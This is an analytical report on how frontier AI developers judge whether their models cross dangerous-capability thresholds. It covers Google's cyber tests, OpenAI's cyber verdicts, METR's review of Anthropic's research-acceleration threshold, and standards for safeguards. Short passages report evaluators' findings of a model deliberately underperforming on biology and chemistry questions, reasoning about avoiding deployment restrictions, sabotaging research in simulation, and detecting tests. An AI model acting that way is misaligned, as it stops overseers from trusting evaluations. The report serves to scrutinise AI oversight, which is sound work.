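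### Elicitation

Suppose Heron succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Testers who try ten times will miss the ability about 90% of the time, and testers who try 200 times will miss it about 13% of the time. An attacker with a script can try thousands of times. In the cyber tests for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt worked. A reader judging such a test needs to know how many attempts the testers made, what tools the model had and how much time it was allowed. Google concedes in its current framework that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing the risk.

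Refusals can also lower a model's score. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions, which made it look weaker than related models. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This correction doesn't catch a model that gives wrong answers on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in fields like biology and chemistry, and recorded cases where the model reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Larkfield could benefit from such underperformance just by not investigating it.

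The problem may be growing. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the Google model of that name, introduced in September 2026, detects much more often that it is being tested. The blogger finds the effect on the model's results unclear.

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge at a very high reasoning setting, and restarted it when it gave up or asked for hints. A reviewer can compare a developer's set-up with this one, and can later check whether customers beat the official score within weeks using public tools, which would show that the elicitation was weak. The tested version matters too. Outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google relied on its own measurements to conclude that the final version was not materially more capable.

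### Comparing the score with a cut-off

Google sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert should go off before a model reaches the critical level. If a model triggers the alert, but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold. There is a good reason for this, since an alert that every new model triggers gives no warning. But the clause also allows Google to raise a cut-off after seeing a model's score. Outsiders could look for evidence of this by checking when Google set the cut-off, but only if Google publishes it.

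Developers often do not publish the threshold they compare a model's test score with. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which 1 is the score of a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04. Google says 1.27 is below its alert threshold but does not give the threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the next model is likely to reach it. OpenAI did publish an indicative threshold for one of its biology tests. It is 36.4%, the 80th percentile score among twelve experts with doctorates who took the test. Because the figure is public, outsiders can argue for a stricter one, such as the median expert's score.

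Very little evidence can also decide whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. OpenAI judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, and later explained that the model lacked the necessary operational consistency. On CVE-Bench, the consistency test, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. A difference that small could be luck, but luck probably didn't decide the classification, because GPT-5.2-Codex also did much worse on Cyber Range, scoring 53% against 80%.

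### Who has to prove what

People then interpret the scores. At Google, cybersecurity experts review the results of the cyber tests and decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Staff opinion can also be part of the evidence. Anthropic surveyed its own employees about AI-accelerated research, and METR has reviewed that survey.

At this step the burden of proof matters more than the experts' skill. Suppose Larkfield's reviewers put the chance that Heron has crossed the threshold at 30%. Heron counts as below the threshold if the company declares a crossing only when the reviewers think it more likely than not, but not if the company requires the chance of a crossing to be under 5%. The classification changes even though the tests are the same and nobody has misread a result. A developer can consistently get lenient answers by requiring proof that a model has crossed the threshold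 and accepting a lack of proof as enough to conclude that it hasn't.

Google's written rule rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model has not reached a critical level. If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached one, it treats the model as having done so and applies the corresponding mitigations. It initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis it concluded that the model had not, which may well have been right. A director could ask how often further analysis has moved a verdict towards "crossed" and how often away from it. The exact question the company put to its reviewers might also show commercial influence, though it is internal to the company.

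### Tests that finish after the release

A developer can also decide before the evidence is complete. Google's framework allows it to skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. Google began giving Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders on 30 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. It published its account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October.

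These dates do not prove that Google finished its tests late. The full safety report is 217 pages long, by thezvi's count, and a company can finish testing long before it finishes writing. Starting with a small group of defenders is also sensible. To judge the timing, a reviewer should find out when Google completed the assessment and how many outside users the model had at that point.

### Google's replaced cyber test

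Watchorn and Frederiksen, board members of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, point out that Google changed both its cyber threshold and the test for it shortly before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Under the February 2025 framework, a model crossed the threshold if it cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". Since September 2025, a model has had to provide "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on the old test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of the 13 on a new test. Watchorn and Frederiksen argue that a model that may have crossed the threshold under the old rules could fall below it under the new ones without being any safer.

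Google's own report confirms all three scores. The old set has 50 challenges, each testing a single task, such as developing an exploit for a known flaw. The 13 new ones simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to scout a network, break into one machine and then move to another. Google developed the new set with the same outside partner because it expected the old one to become inadequate soon.

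Several facts support Google's account. A test on which one model scores 11 out of 12 leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the next. Google published the old result next to the new one, accepted that the model had set off the alert, and kept its mitigations in place. It also counted two challenges that the model had solved by an unintended shortcut, after its experts concluded that the model could probably have solved them properly. A company trying to hide progress could have left those out and reported 9. Google had publicly tied the old score to the alert, not to the critical level, so the evidence supports only Watchorn and Frederiksen's "may have".

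The new test measures whether a model can complete a whole attack, while the February wording concerns how much a model lowers an attack's cost. Google divides an attack into seven stages. Suppose one stage accounts for a tenth of the cost, and a model fully automates the other six. The attack now costs a tenth of what it did, which would meet the February wording, but the model fails every end-to-end challenge because it gets stuck at the remaining stage. Google writes that "full or partial automation" of the key skills is how AI would make sophisticated attacks cheaper. The model's failure on all 13 challenges is therefore little evidence about partial automation, and Google reported no partial scores. It described the results as preliminary but still wrote that they "confirm" the model is below the critical level.

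So the old set did need replacing, but the new one cannot support the verdict. On the published evidence, "cannot rule out" would have been the safer label, though Google's experts presumably knew more than the scores showed. The label matters because, under Google's current framework, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

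Google DeepMind (2025) said the September rewording was meant to sharpen its definitions and identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The new cyber definition is harder to check because it omits the only number in the old one. The revision also affected the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off that alert, but Gemini 3 Pro did not under the revised framework, which Google calls better calibrated to real-world harm. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on another. Google kept its mitigations in this area too.

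Google also dropped some tests. It had earlier used several other sets of challenges to test for a separate threshold on autonomous attacks, according to *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. By Gemini 3 Pro, Google had retired its other cyber tests, saying they added little to the main one. Its summary of results lists a verdict only for the threshold on help to attackers.

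Google wrote in November 2025 that it hoped to publish more about the new test. In February 2026, it reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. It gave no cyber scores, so readers cannot tell whether the new model solved none of the 13 challenges or five. An auditor could most usefully request the partial scores, the date Google commissioned the new set, and a verdict on Gemini 3 Pro under the February wording.

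### What thirteen failures can establish

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of solving any challenge of a given kind, and the results are independent. The chance that it fails all 13 is (1 − *p*)¹³. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with 13 failures at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

Zero successes in 13 challenges therefore rules out only success rates above about 21%. A model that could complete one such attack in ten would still fail all 13 about a quarter of the time. To lower the limit to 5%, Google would need to run 59 challenges and have the model fail all of them.

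The calculation assumes that the 13 challenges are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and there are reasons to doubt this. Google and its partner wrote them to be harder than the old set. If they are also harder than the attacks criminals would attempt, the true success rate on those attacks could be well above 21%. However, simulated networks are often cleaner than real ones, as OpenAI says of its own, which would make the challenges easier than real attacks. The challenges may also resemble one another. Google designed its new set to cover seven types of attack. If a model would solve either all or none of the challenges of each type, the test effectively has seven independent results, and the limit rises to about 35%.

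A task also counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a limited number of attempts, so the upper limit on the success rate depends on elicitation too. This doesn't make a high success rate likely, and the most probable rate after 13 failures is still zero. But a company that has promised to act when it cannot rule out a crossing needs a test that can do so.

### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

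OpenAI reached a different verdict after a similar zero score in February 2026. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. However, it solved 12 of 15 on OpenAI's own Cyber Range, and it was the first model to reach the warning score, which OpenAI calls a canary threshold, on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out a crossing.

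| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex may have reached High | The safeguards for High, at release |
| 7 August | Astra may have reached Critical | Stricter security, and a pause for internal Astra work that fell short of it |
| 1 September | Astra has reached Critical | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, in the same announcement |

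In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments.

The evidence for the September verdict included another replaced test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on the new version than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's replacement tested the same skill as the original, so the two results bear on the same question, unlike those from Google's old and new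 tests. The replacement also confirmed a result that was unwelcome for OpenAI, which makes a self-serving motive hard to see.

Specialists then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. The threshold's exploit condition requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, though a company that wanted to avoid doing so could have argued that two systems are not many.

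### Less bias, or a later verdict

Precautionary treatment weakens the usual motive for leniency. If a company must apply the same safeguards whether a crossing is certain or only possible, its staff gain nothing by arguing that the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed, and a company that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could have cited Irregular's result of zero.

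Commercial pressure can shift to the decision to rule out a crossing, which is also a judgement. In the same system card, OpenAI ruled out a High rating for AI self-improvement based on two tests, one of which had only 20 problems. Apollo found in the same period that the model was better than human experts at sabotaging AI research in a simple simulated setting. That ability is different from the one in OpenAI's threshold, so the ruling may be right, but OpenAI explained it much less than the cyber decision. A reviewer who concentrates on the more visible "cannot rule out" findings will miss the decisions where leniency now benefits the company.

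The practice can also postpone a verdict, and how much this matters depends on what the verdict would change. In February a verdict would have changed little, because GPT-5.3-Codex already had the safeguards for High. A month later OpenAI gave the same kind of protection to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The delay mattered a great deal in August, because only a declared Critical rating triggers the duty to halt development. Astra was instead under a partial pause for 25 days, and the formal verdict came with the announcement that the safeguards were good enough.

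OpenAI may have needed that long to collect the evidence. The new exploit test supports this explanation, because it covers flaws from June to August and OpenAI cannot have finished it before August. OpenAI also tightened its controls before it was certain, extending its monitoring beyond training and testing to all use of Astra with tools as soon as it made the provisional finding. But the same public dates would also fit if the company had delayed the verdict until it would cost it little. The date on which OpenAI's experts first built a working attack on the hardened systems could distinguish the two explanations. The timing is unremarkable if they did so around 20 August, but if they did so on 8 August, the other three weeks need explaining.

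A board could limit the problem by requiring every provisional finding to trigger the same measures as a declared crossing, including any halt, and to expire on a fixed date. After that date, the company would have to treat the threshold as crossed unless it had published evidence that the model had not crossed it.

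## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's judgment about whether it has crossed a threshold with the evidence behind it, but in 2026 METR could do so for one of Anthropic's thresholds. It reviewed two of the company's risk reports, the periodic documents in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are, and spent eleven weeks working with internal data. The dispute was over whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors enough to cross a threshold in the company's own policy. In August, Anthropic said they were not. On 2 November it told investors that it might cross the threshold imminently, and on 10 November that it had.

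If AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, a company's models may improve faster than its staff can test and protect them. This danger can arise without anyone misusing a model. Anthropic has warned investors of it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's stock-market filing.

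### What counts as a crossing

In February 2026, Anthropic's published argument was about automation, meaning AI that takes over research work entirely. The policy it applied in November also covers acceleration that falls short of this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the text and describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on how fast successive models improve, and it applies if Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling that meets these conditions:

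- The models improve as much in one year as they would in two years at the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. The choice of baseline can decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, apart from one good stretch at 12 a year, and now gain 21. The current pace is 2.1 times the usual rate but only 1.75 times the best one. Comparing with the best stretch avoids a false alarm after a slow period, but someone at the company has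 to decide how long a good stretch must last to count, and counting a short burst would raise the baseline and delay the alarm.

Two other words in the policy favour caution. The cause only has to be "plausible", so Anthropic can't avoid the threshold by arguing that nobody has proved AI responsible. An expected doubling also counts, so the company doesn't have to wait for the doubling to show up in its data.

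The policy also separates the pace of progress from the productivity of individual researchers. The distinction matters because the productivity figures are much larger. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note published by METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher achieves. That would not meet the threshold, because research also needs experiments, computing power and decisions that extra code does not speed up.

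### The February report and the staff survey

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey in which it asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

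METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, sharply criticized this evidence. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

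Suppose a company asks 20 employees and all of them answer no. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be consistent with up to about 14% of the staff saying yes, by the same calculation as for Google's 13 failed challenges. Yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish an employee who thinks there is a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague from one who thinks the chance is zero, since both will probably answer no. If everyone in the sample believed the chance was 40%, the company could still report a unanimous no. The respondents also work for the company whose product they are assessing.

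METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one person's missing answer to a question as a negative. In the example above, this would turn 19 negative answers into 20, which hardly changes the statistics. But a person who skips such a question may be the one with doubts, and the error made Anthropic's evidence look better than it was. METR called it a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, though nothing in METR's summary suggests that Anthropic did it on purpose.

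METR also objected to Anthropic's argument, which addressed full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. That possibility had become the relevant one by the autumn.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because by May it had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

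That later evidence did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report. A reviewer who checks only whether the company turned out to be right would find no fault with the February decision, even though an informed outsider considered the evidence for it inadequate. If Anthropic reasons the same way about a more capable model, it may reach the wrong answer. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and evidence that would show an acceleration earlier.

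Anthropic planned to revise the public report, so METR wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic had argued before METR objected.

### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The company therefore had to rely more on trends and judgement.

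Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it still put the acceleration from AI at "less than a factor of 2", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It was fairly confident that the speed-up during 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but believed that its models had since become a key factor in keeping up the faster pace.

Outsiders learned how close Anthropic had come to the threshold only on 5 November, when METR published a review based on the unredacted report. Zinner recounts that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was therefore accurate, but it was also consistent with a factor of 1.2, which would have led a reader to think the threshold was years away. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

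In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold", although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal check on Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR's review was instead part of a wider project that Anthropic had invited it to carry out.

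Anthropic kept publishing estimates of the speed-up as it released models. In September it estimated 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and it estimated about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The September estimate does not exclude a speed-up of 2, so it does not establish that the speed-up was below the threshold.

### What METR found inside

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. The staff could study scores for unreleased models, the growth of training compute, forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published.

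The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The other published estimates vary a good deal.

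| Estimate | Speed-up | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's own assessment in September |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Anthropic's index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, from the private August report | 1.97 | Anthropic's figures up to mid-July |
| METR, main measurement | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | The index, including unreleased models |
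| METR, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same index |
| METR, all developers' models together | 1.4 | A wider set of models |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | All the evidence it saw |

Much of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic has its newest models for some time before releasing them, so an outsider who looked only at released models would have measured a slower pace than the company could see.

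The threshold is a factor of 2, close enough to the estimate of 1.9 that the uncertainty matters. If the true ratio is as likely to lie above 1.9 as below it, and the upper half of METR's interval follows a normal curve, the standard deviation on that side is (2.8 − 1.9) / 1.96, or about 0.46. The threshold is then 0.22 standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about 40%. This rough figure ignores the spread between methods, but it means that neither "crossed" nor "not crossed" is a safe conclusion from this measurement alone.

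METR's measurement also doesn't quite match the policy. METR compared the current pace with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas one of Anthropic's comparisons is with its fastest extended progress without AI. If progress was uneven in the earlier period, the ratio to the fastest stretch would be below 1.9. METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. That could also explain the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR's other explanation was that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

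METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, an 80% share means AI added 0.8 and other causes 0.2, so AI alone would not have doubled the pace. The policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the acceleration.

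Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company. The two figures can be reconciled. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85, times as fast.

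METR had reasons to expect a smaller number. Ideas usually get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so it wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising. After seeing the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe there was one, although they still disagreed among themselves. Their change of mind is some evidence of an acceleration, but readers can't assess what persuaded them. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

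### Two weeks in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did this work. A company that does so in the United States must file a prospectus describing the risks to investors, and Anthropic amended the paragraph about this threshold twice. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from techtrenches.dev, gives the dates of the product releases and the listing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
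|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus and warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only after it has occurred |
| 29 October | METR finishes its work at the company |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it has in the past failed to notice an acceleration in time |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
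| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and writes that it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic writes that it has met the threshold |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

In the last version, Anthropic explained that its determination reflected how fast its research was moving and how capable it thought later models would be, not the performance of the models it already had. It removed its earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. UA.News independently relays the wording of 2 November. The public account of the 10 November determination is Zinner's, in a newsletter that lists a bot as co-author, so a director or auditor should read the amendment itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy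 page.

As Zinner observes, the system card of 9 November and the filing of 10 November can both be right. The card covered one model, and the filing covered where Anthropic's research was heading. Anthropic also wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of its researchers, so the model could only have met the threshold through the pace of progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the assessors as her colleagues, reached a similar conclusion before Anthropic announced its determination. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as writing that, from her reading of their report and of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". METR's findings match the conditions in the policy. The pace had roughly doubled, AI probably caused most of the gain, and METR saw no bottleneck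 that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this last point.

The case against her reading is that METR's central measurement falls just short of 2 and uses a more generous baseline than the policy does. Whether Anthropic had already observed a crossing was therefore a close call. Her reading is much stronger if the test is what Anthropic should expect, because a company whose pace is already near 2 and still rising should expect to pass 2. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra agreed on the urgent need for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", after a sceptic complained that METR's report was "missing too much".

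Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered METR on the day it published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

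Five days later, Anthropic stated in a legal document for investors that the threshold had been met. The company had presumably been working on the question before McCandlish wrote. Its redactions to METR's report included the forecasts that would justify the answer.

### Placement, crossing and safeguards

The wording of the acceleration test is fairly demanding of Anthropic, because an expectation alone can count as crossing. A developer that wanted to avoid ever crossing would not have written it that way. But crossing now has much weaker consequences than it once did, because the February rewrite removed the pledge to pause. Less than nine months later, Anthropic met a threshold, and no pause followed automatically.

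The order of events looks bad for Anthropic, but it does not show why the company made the change. Internal forecasts from the weeks before the rewrite would be better evidence. If they already showed research speeding up towards a doubling, the people who dropped the old pledge knew it was about to become expensive. Such forecasts may well exist, because McCandlish wrote that Anthropic began the process with METR "earlier in the year" in anticipation of further acceleration.

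Outsiders judged the same evidence as Anthropic on whether the threshold had been crossed, which allows an unusually direct test of bias. METR's staff saw the private figures and had no shares to sell, though they depended on Anthropic for access. Most of them leaned the same way as Anthropic's researchers about the July models, and they agreed with the company about the level of risk in both May and November. On this record, Anthropic's verdicts were not clearly more lenient than METR's.

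Anthropic's presentation made the threshold look further away in two ways. It counted a missing answer as a no, and it described a factor of about 1.97 as less than 2. METR had to correct the impression each time. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, and honest staff who hope for a particular answer can easily make such choices. But the cases do justify asking Anthropic for the number whenever it publishes only a comparison.

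Anthropic's commercial incentive is hard to judge because the company could gain from either declaring or denying a crossing. A crossing brings scrutiny and new safety work, which is a reason to deny it. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. To an investor who believes that plan, a declaration nine days before the shares began trading was good news about the product. The company's lawyers also had reason to prefer disclosing a crossing in the prospectus. Critics could have blamed a denial on compliance costs and can blame the declaration on the share sale, so the commercial incentives don't show which motive was at work.

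An auditor could narrow this down with the dated drafts of the filing and the forecasts behind the final version. The most useful fact would be the date when Anthropic's researchers first expected a doubling. An early November date would mean the company disclosed it promptly, while an August date would mean it kept an important finding from the public for three months, during which it released Claude Opus 5.5.

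The safeguard judgement is the least settled of the three. METR agreed that the July models were low-risk, but that assessment did not cover the future models on which Anthropic based its determination. When it declared the threshold met, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy lists plans for this situation, including records of all critical AI development work, the use of AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems, and systematic assessments of whether its models pursue unintended aims. Tougher measures appear only among Anthropic's recommendations to the industry. The policy's plans concern activity inside the company. The acceleration takes place there too, so withholding Mythos 5.2 from customers would have done little about this danger.

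On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. techtrenches.dev objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning, but a stock index was adding the company the same day, which forces some funds to buy. A delay that investors welcome is weak evidence either that a company put safety above revenue or that it acted to please them.

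## Checking whether the safeguards are enough

Once a developer has declared a crossing, or said that it cannot rule one out, the release depends on the safeguard judgement alone. Outsiders usually see less of this judgement than of the others, partly because a company that published every gap in its defences would help the people it wants to stop. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August risk report, as ai.rud.is notes. A reviewer can still check how the company reasoned from the threat to its verdict, and what standard it used for that verdict.

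### From the threat to the signature

The first step is to name the threat, meaning who might do what with the model. Larkfield might decide that its safeguards have to stop a science graduate working alone on a known pathogen, but not a state laboratory with its own experts. That choice determines how hard the later tests have to be. Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections against the theft of model weights cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. It says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

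A company can also leave a threat out of its framework. Anthropic's policy does not require it to rate the threat of attacks on computer systems, although according to ai.rud.is these attacks account for more of the changes in the August report than anything else. Anthropic still held its model Mythos 5 back from general release until it had new filters ready. No published threshold required this strict decision, so Anthropic could have released the model sooner without breaking its policy.

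Next, the company lists its layers of protection, which for Larkfield are Heron's refusal training, its filter, and a team that monitors use and bans accounts. Extra layers help only if they fail on different requests. If the refusal training misses 10% of dangerous requests and the filter also misses 10%, together they miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but still 10% if both miss the same ones. A company that multiplies the two rates without testing the layers together is assuming the favourable case, that their failures are unrelated.

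Then the company pays people to attack the layers of safeguards. Their results depend on their skill, how much time they have, and whether they attack the version customers will use.

Larkfield estimates the residual risk from these results. Suppose 20 people a year would try to make a pathogen with Heron's help, the safeguards fail against 3% of them, and the help raises a novice's chance of success from 2 in 100 to 10 in 100. The residual risk is 20 × 0.03 × 0.08, or 0.048 extra successes a year, about one every 21 years. Without safeguards it would be 1.6 a year. But all these inputs are partly guesses. If the number of people, the failure rate and the added help are each three times as high as Larkfield thinks, the residual risk is 27 times as high, at 1.3 a year. Three optimistic guesses are therefore enough to change the verdict, even if everyone involved is honest.

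OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approval to stronger protections, according to the company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Executives make the final decision, and they have to compare the residual risk with some standard of what is acceptable.

### The pass mark

Most frameworks express that standard with an adjective or adverb. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier, at a point the phrase doesn't specify. In its 2025 policy, quoted in the forum post *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic promised to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". The 2026 version works differently. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads its basic principle as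 flexibility plus a "strong argument", with outsiders mainly having to trust the company.

| Company | What the safeguards have to achieve | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None |
| Anthropic, 2025, for misaligned models | Reduce the risks "to acceptable levels" | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Support a "strong argument", in thezvi's reading | None |
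| Google, 2026 | Reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Keep the model from lying in more than half of cases on a test called MASK | 50% |

Stelling and colleagues describe a checkable standard. The company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets the score that safeguards must reach on a measure of protection once a model reaches a given score on a measure of danger. If Larkfield wrote that it would accept at most one extra successful attack in 100 years, anyone could see that one in 21 years was too many, or that next year's framework had loosened the limit to one in 50 years. Without a stated tolerance, the company in effect defines acceptable risk by choosing its safeguards. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance.

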